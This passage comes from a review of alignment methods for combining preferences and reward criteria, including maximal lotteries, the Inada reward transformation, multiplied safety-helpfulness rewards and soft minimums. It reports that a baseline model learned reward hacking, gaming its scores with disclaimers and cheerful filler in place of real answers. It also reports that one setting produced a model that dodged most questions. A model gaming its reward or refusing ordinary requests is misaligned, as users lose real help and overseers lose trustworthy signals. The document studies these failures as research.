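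The political argument is weaker than the technical one. A company could already collect comparisons from a representative sample of the public and train on them in its own data centre, because the comparisons are small. EGGROLL makes it easier for people to take part in the training without handing their preferences to a company. Somebody would still have to choose the starting model, the prompts and the participants. Participants could also steer the model by reporting false fitness values, which are hard to audit because each is a single number.

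### Evidence from larger models

*Jackpot!* cites earlier tests of Nash-style training on a dataset of summaries that people had compared as evidence on human data. In the first of these tests, a model trained with a method called Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with a version of the same model trained by RLHF, according to the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). The review also notes that Nash-MD's optimisation problem is harder to solve. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the comparisons, so no person compared the final summaries here either.

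Tsai and colleagues studied a newer method, Direct Nash Optimization, on two open models. In each of three rounds, each model wrote five answers to a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them along with its own answer. The model then trained on pairs of answers with clearly different scores. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

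GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. In a separate set of Llama runs, leaving GPT-4o's answers out of the training data lowered the final win rate from 43.9% to 37.0% and removed more than half of the improvement. Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length. Each result comes from a single run in 2024.

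Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test cyclic preferences. Their procedure could hardly have tested them, because it builds its pairs from one score per answer, which rules out cycles. The gains are evidence that repeated training on a model's own answers, with help from a stronger model, is effective, but they provide little evidence about the maximal lottery.

A method that comes closer to the lottery leaves the model's weights alone. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample 64 answers to a prompt, use a preference model to compare every pair, and solve the resulting game exactly by linear programming. The reply is a random draw from the solution, which is a maximal lottery over the 64 answers if the preference model is right. They compared the replies with reference answers from three datasets:

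| Dataset | Win rate of a single answer | Win rate with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

An AI judge saw each pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as a draw. With only 100 prompts per dataset, each figure could easily be off by several points, but the last two gains are too large to be explained by sampling error. The table shows that choosing among 64 answers beats taking the first one, but not that a lottery is a better way to choose than a simple score. The method also takes a lot of computation, at 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

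Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound on how badly the chosen lottery can lose to a rival. The bound grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the base model covers the possible answers. That measure is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely answer. If the least likely answer has a one-in-a-million chance, the theorem requires several million samples. The guarantee is therefore useful for short lists of answers but almost uninformative for open-ended text.

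To do what a reward model can't, all these methods need a preference model that can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested whether preference models can do this, using artificial cycles made from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Each of three answers beat another on a different quality, and in some cases a fourth answer beat all three. The preference models first learned to recognise the fourth answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle, except for one of the simpler models, which never did. This makes the table of percentages in *Jackpot!* easier to justify, since a good preference model could replace it. But the experiment didn't train a policy on those preferences, so it doesn't show whether a large model would learn the right mixture of answers.

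Other researchers mostly cite *Jackpot!* for its theory. Hosseini and colleagues credit it with connecting Nash-style training to social choice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites it and a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues for the explicit link to maximal lotteries. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) lists maximal-lottery alignment among several approaches that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, but adds that some of these connections "remain preprint-level rather than settled practice".

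## Reshaping rewards before adding them together

The maximal lottery combines the preferences of different people. Even when everyone agrees, developers still have to combine several criteria for a good answer. A common approach is to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then train the policy on a weighted sum of the two scores. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues reshape the scores before summing them.

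### How a sum hides a bad score

Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 0.5 on both. Each adds up to 1, so training treats them as equally good. The May 2026 workshop version of the paper by Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrates the problem with two answers that get the same total. Both respond to someone in a county jail who asks about common ways to escape. One recommends destroying the building and everyone in it, while the other mentions a broken window and warns that this could cause harm.

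A sum also counts every point of improvement equally. Raising helpfulness from 3 to 4 adds as much to the total as raising harmlessness from −2 to −1, so the policy improves on whichever score is easier to raise. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model trained on an equal-weight sum of three rewards improved in helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.68, but its honesty score slipped from 0.30 to 0.29 and its truthfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

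Training a single reward model on both kinds of judgement doesn't remove the conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model learns different tendencies from the two objectives, and that these conflict within the model when it is trained on both.

### The Inada conditions and the new formula

Economists usually assume that an extra unit of something matters more to people who have little of it. The Inada conditions make this precise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain them with bread:

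1. More bread always gives more satisfaction.
2. Each extra piece adds less than the one before.
3. The value of an extra piece falls towards zero as the amount of bread grows without limit.
4. The value of an extra piece rises without limit as the amount of bread approaches zero.

A standard function with these properties is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C when γ = 1

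The parameter γ sets the curvature. At γ = 0, the function is a straight line, and each extra piece of bread adds the same value. At γ = 1, a person is indifferent between keeping what she has and a coin toss that would double or halve it.

Rewards can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number isn't defined. The Inada reward transformation (IRT) therefore uses CRRA only above a threshold τ, with a straight line below it:

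IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the lowest score that counts as satisfactory. The slope β sets the penalty for each point below it, and γ determines how quickly gains above it lose value. A developer can transform every reward or only some of them. Transforming harmlessness alone, with τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, separates the two answers:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Harmlessness after IRT | New total |
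|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The straight line does not satisfy the fourth Inada condition, because the penalty per point stays at 2 however low the score falls. A large enough gain in helpfulness can therefore still make up for harm. If A scored 5 for helpfulness, its new total would be 1, and it would beat B.

### The experiment

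Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these settings on Google's Gemma 2B, which served as the policy and as both reward models. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, in which people compared two final replies to the same conversation. The researchers trained the reward models on half of each training set, and the policy on prompts from the other half of the helpfulness set. For each criterion, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the IRT model's answers in about 2,000 test conversations with those of a model trained on the plain sum.

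The researchers also ran two ablations, which each switch off one part of the transformation:

| Setting | Harmlessness: win rate | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: win rate | Helpfulness: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No curvature (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

These win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons. The IRT model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. If a tie counts as half a win, the model scored 61% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

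The sample answers show that the baseline model, trained on the plain sum, had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When asked for hot dog toppings, it named none, wished the user a great day with a smiley face, and added that it was not a doctor. Disclaimers of this kind raised its harmlessness score, and cheerful phrases such as "I hope this helps!" raised its helpfulness score. The IRT model suggested onions, garlic powder and Sriracha. It also correctly identified Barbie's boyfriend as Ken, while the baseline answered that she had no love interest.

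### How much the result supports the theory

Removing the curvature lowers the tie-adjusted score from 61% to 57% on harmlessness and raises it from 52% to 59% on helpfulness. Both changes are modest, so the logarithm, the most distinctively economic part of the formula, contributes little. Most of the gain seems to come from the steeper penalty, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues also consider β the more important parameter.

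But the other ablation is hard to reconcile with the theory. The model dodged so many questions that it won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons. It should have become more willing to answer questions, because with β = 1 and a logarithm above zero, an extra point of harmlessness is never worth more than in the plain sum and is often worth less.

The appendix reports results for 24 combinations of settings, and several are just as strange. Raising the slope to 3 without curvature cut the harmlessness win rate to 25%, so a heavier penalty for harm produced a more harmful model than the baseline. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1, with the chosen slope and curvature, reduced the harmlessness win rate to 50%, which erased the gain.

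The most telling rows are those with β = 1 and γ = 0, where the transformation only subtracts τ from every score. This can't change which policy is best, because every answer loses the same amount. Yet the results moved a long way:

| Threshold (β = 1, γ = 0) | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 66% | 51% |
| −1 | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 53% |

Differences of this size can evidently arise from the training process without any change in the goal. The paper's standard errors of about one percentage point account for the limited number of test conversations, but not for variation between training runs. The researchers also used validation data to pick the best of 24 settings. If that choice favored a lucky training run, testing the same model on new conversations wouldn't correct for it. The 75% is therefore weak evidence for the formula. The judge was also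 a model from the same family as the policy, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger models.

### The missing zero

A threshold also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one, because only their differences matter. Adding 2 to the harmlessness score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, but it turns A's scores into 3 and 0, and B's into 0.5 and 2.5. The plain sums still tie at 3, but after IRT, A gets 3 and B gets 1.75, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. A single threshold may therefore be stricter on some prompts than on others.

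Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already dealt with this by scoring each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt. Their transformed reward is log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the log probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. If judgements on different criteria are independent, the sum of these rewards is the log probability that the answer beats its reference on every criterion.

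In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, but the transformed scores favour the first answer, which has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both criteria, compared with 45% for the second. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile, which requires more computation than a fixed threshold.

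Wang and colleagues reported large gains over the plain sum on the same Anthropic data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared IRT only with the plain sum, so it's unclear whether IRT improves on Wang and colleagues' earlier method.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which compares transformations of a single reward. They trained Gemma 2 2B on each version of the reward and had another model judge the answers. After training on the raw reward, the policy won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting point. It won 47.6% with the transformation of Wang and colleagues, and 70.8% with a plain σ(r − r_ref), without the logarithm. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should have upper and lower limits. IRT has neither limit, although its logarithm grows slowly.

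In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues set limits on the rewards instead of reshaping them. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, the developer first finds the point beyond which a higher reward no longer means a better answer. They then train the model to aim for that point, using a standard constrained optimisation technique. Finding that point requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which IRT doesn't need.

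### Products, vetoes and soft minimums

OpenAI has used a stricter rule in a deployed model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for GPT-5 that, on safety-related prompts, multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns zero however helpful it is. A product ranks answers in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, which is CRRA with γ = 1 applied to both scores. This rule is therefore closer to the Inada conditions than IRT is, and its zero is meaningful because it marks a severe violation of the safety policy. Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made answers both safer and more helpful, but they compared it with training to refuse, which doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

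Vetoes are also common in work on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), failing one essential criterion sets the reward to zero. *CARE* (2026) applies the veto only to rules against reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts criteria into groups that an answer must satisfy jointly, so that success on easy items can't make up for failure on an important one.

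A less drastic replacement for the sum comes from Apple. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, first convert each score to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for answers to the same prompt. This removes the problem of the missing zero. They then combine the scores with a soft minimum:

−(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kz) over the criteria)

When k is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. An answer with z-scores of 2 and −1 has the same average as one with 0.5 on both. At k = 2, the uneven answer scores −0.65, while the even one still scores 0.5.

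Montero and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on medical questions, with five runs per method. For the largest model, the soft minimum reached an average best score of 0.254 on a medical benchmark, against 0.207 for averaging the same z-scores. By the end of training, the soft minimum scored 0.217 and averaging scored 0.042. Five runs are much better evidence than one, and the results support the general idea that low scores should count for more. However, the method is sensitive to how k is set. In single trial runs, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while starting at 1 gave zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model, asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as the soft minimum.

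A rule that concentrates on the lowest score also magnifies the judge's mistakes. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding or averaging is still the default for rubrics. Its remedy is nearly the reverse of IRT's, limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers. This method ranked answers more accurately than the others they tried.

The disagreement depends on what an extreme score means. In the rubrics that Fan and colleagues studied, the score reflects how confident the judge is that an answer meets a criterion, so an extreme score is weak evidence of how much the criterion matters. IRT treats a very low score as a sign of a serious fault. Bradley–Terry scores only partly justify this, because a harmlessness score of −4 instead of −2 means people would reject the answer more consistently, but the answer isn't necessarily twice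 as harmful.

### How this differs from voting

Voting rules such as the maximal lottery use only the direction of each preference. Counting each criterion as one vote would produce a tie here, because A scores higher on helpfulness and B scores higher on harmlessness. IRT breaks the tie by using the size of the scores. Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply, since it concerns rankings, but someone has to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of harmlessness, which separate comparisons on each criterion can't determine.

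IRT also doesn't address disagreement between people. It never reverses the order of two scores on the same criterion, so a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count still does so after the transformation.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, treat the two problems together. They combine criteria with a formula from the theory of social welfare:

(Σ αᵢ rᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

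Here rᵢ is the score on criterion i and must be positive, and αᵢ is the criterion's weight. For two equally weighted scores of 4 and 1, the result is 2.5 when p = 1, 1.6 when p = −1, and close to 1 when p is very negative. The formula ranks answers in the same order as a weighted sum of CRRA utilities with γ = 1 − p. Each group of people can have its own weights and p, so one group might accept a risk for a more useful answer while another would not. Xiong and Singh then look for a policy that satisfies every group, or combine the groups' shortfalls in a second step.
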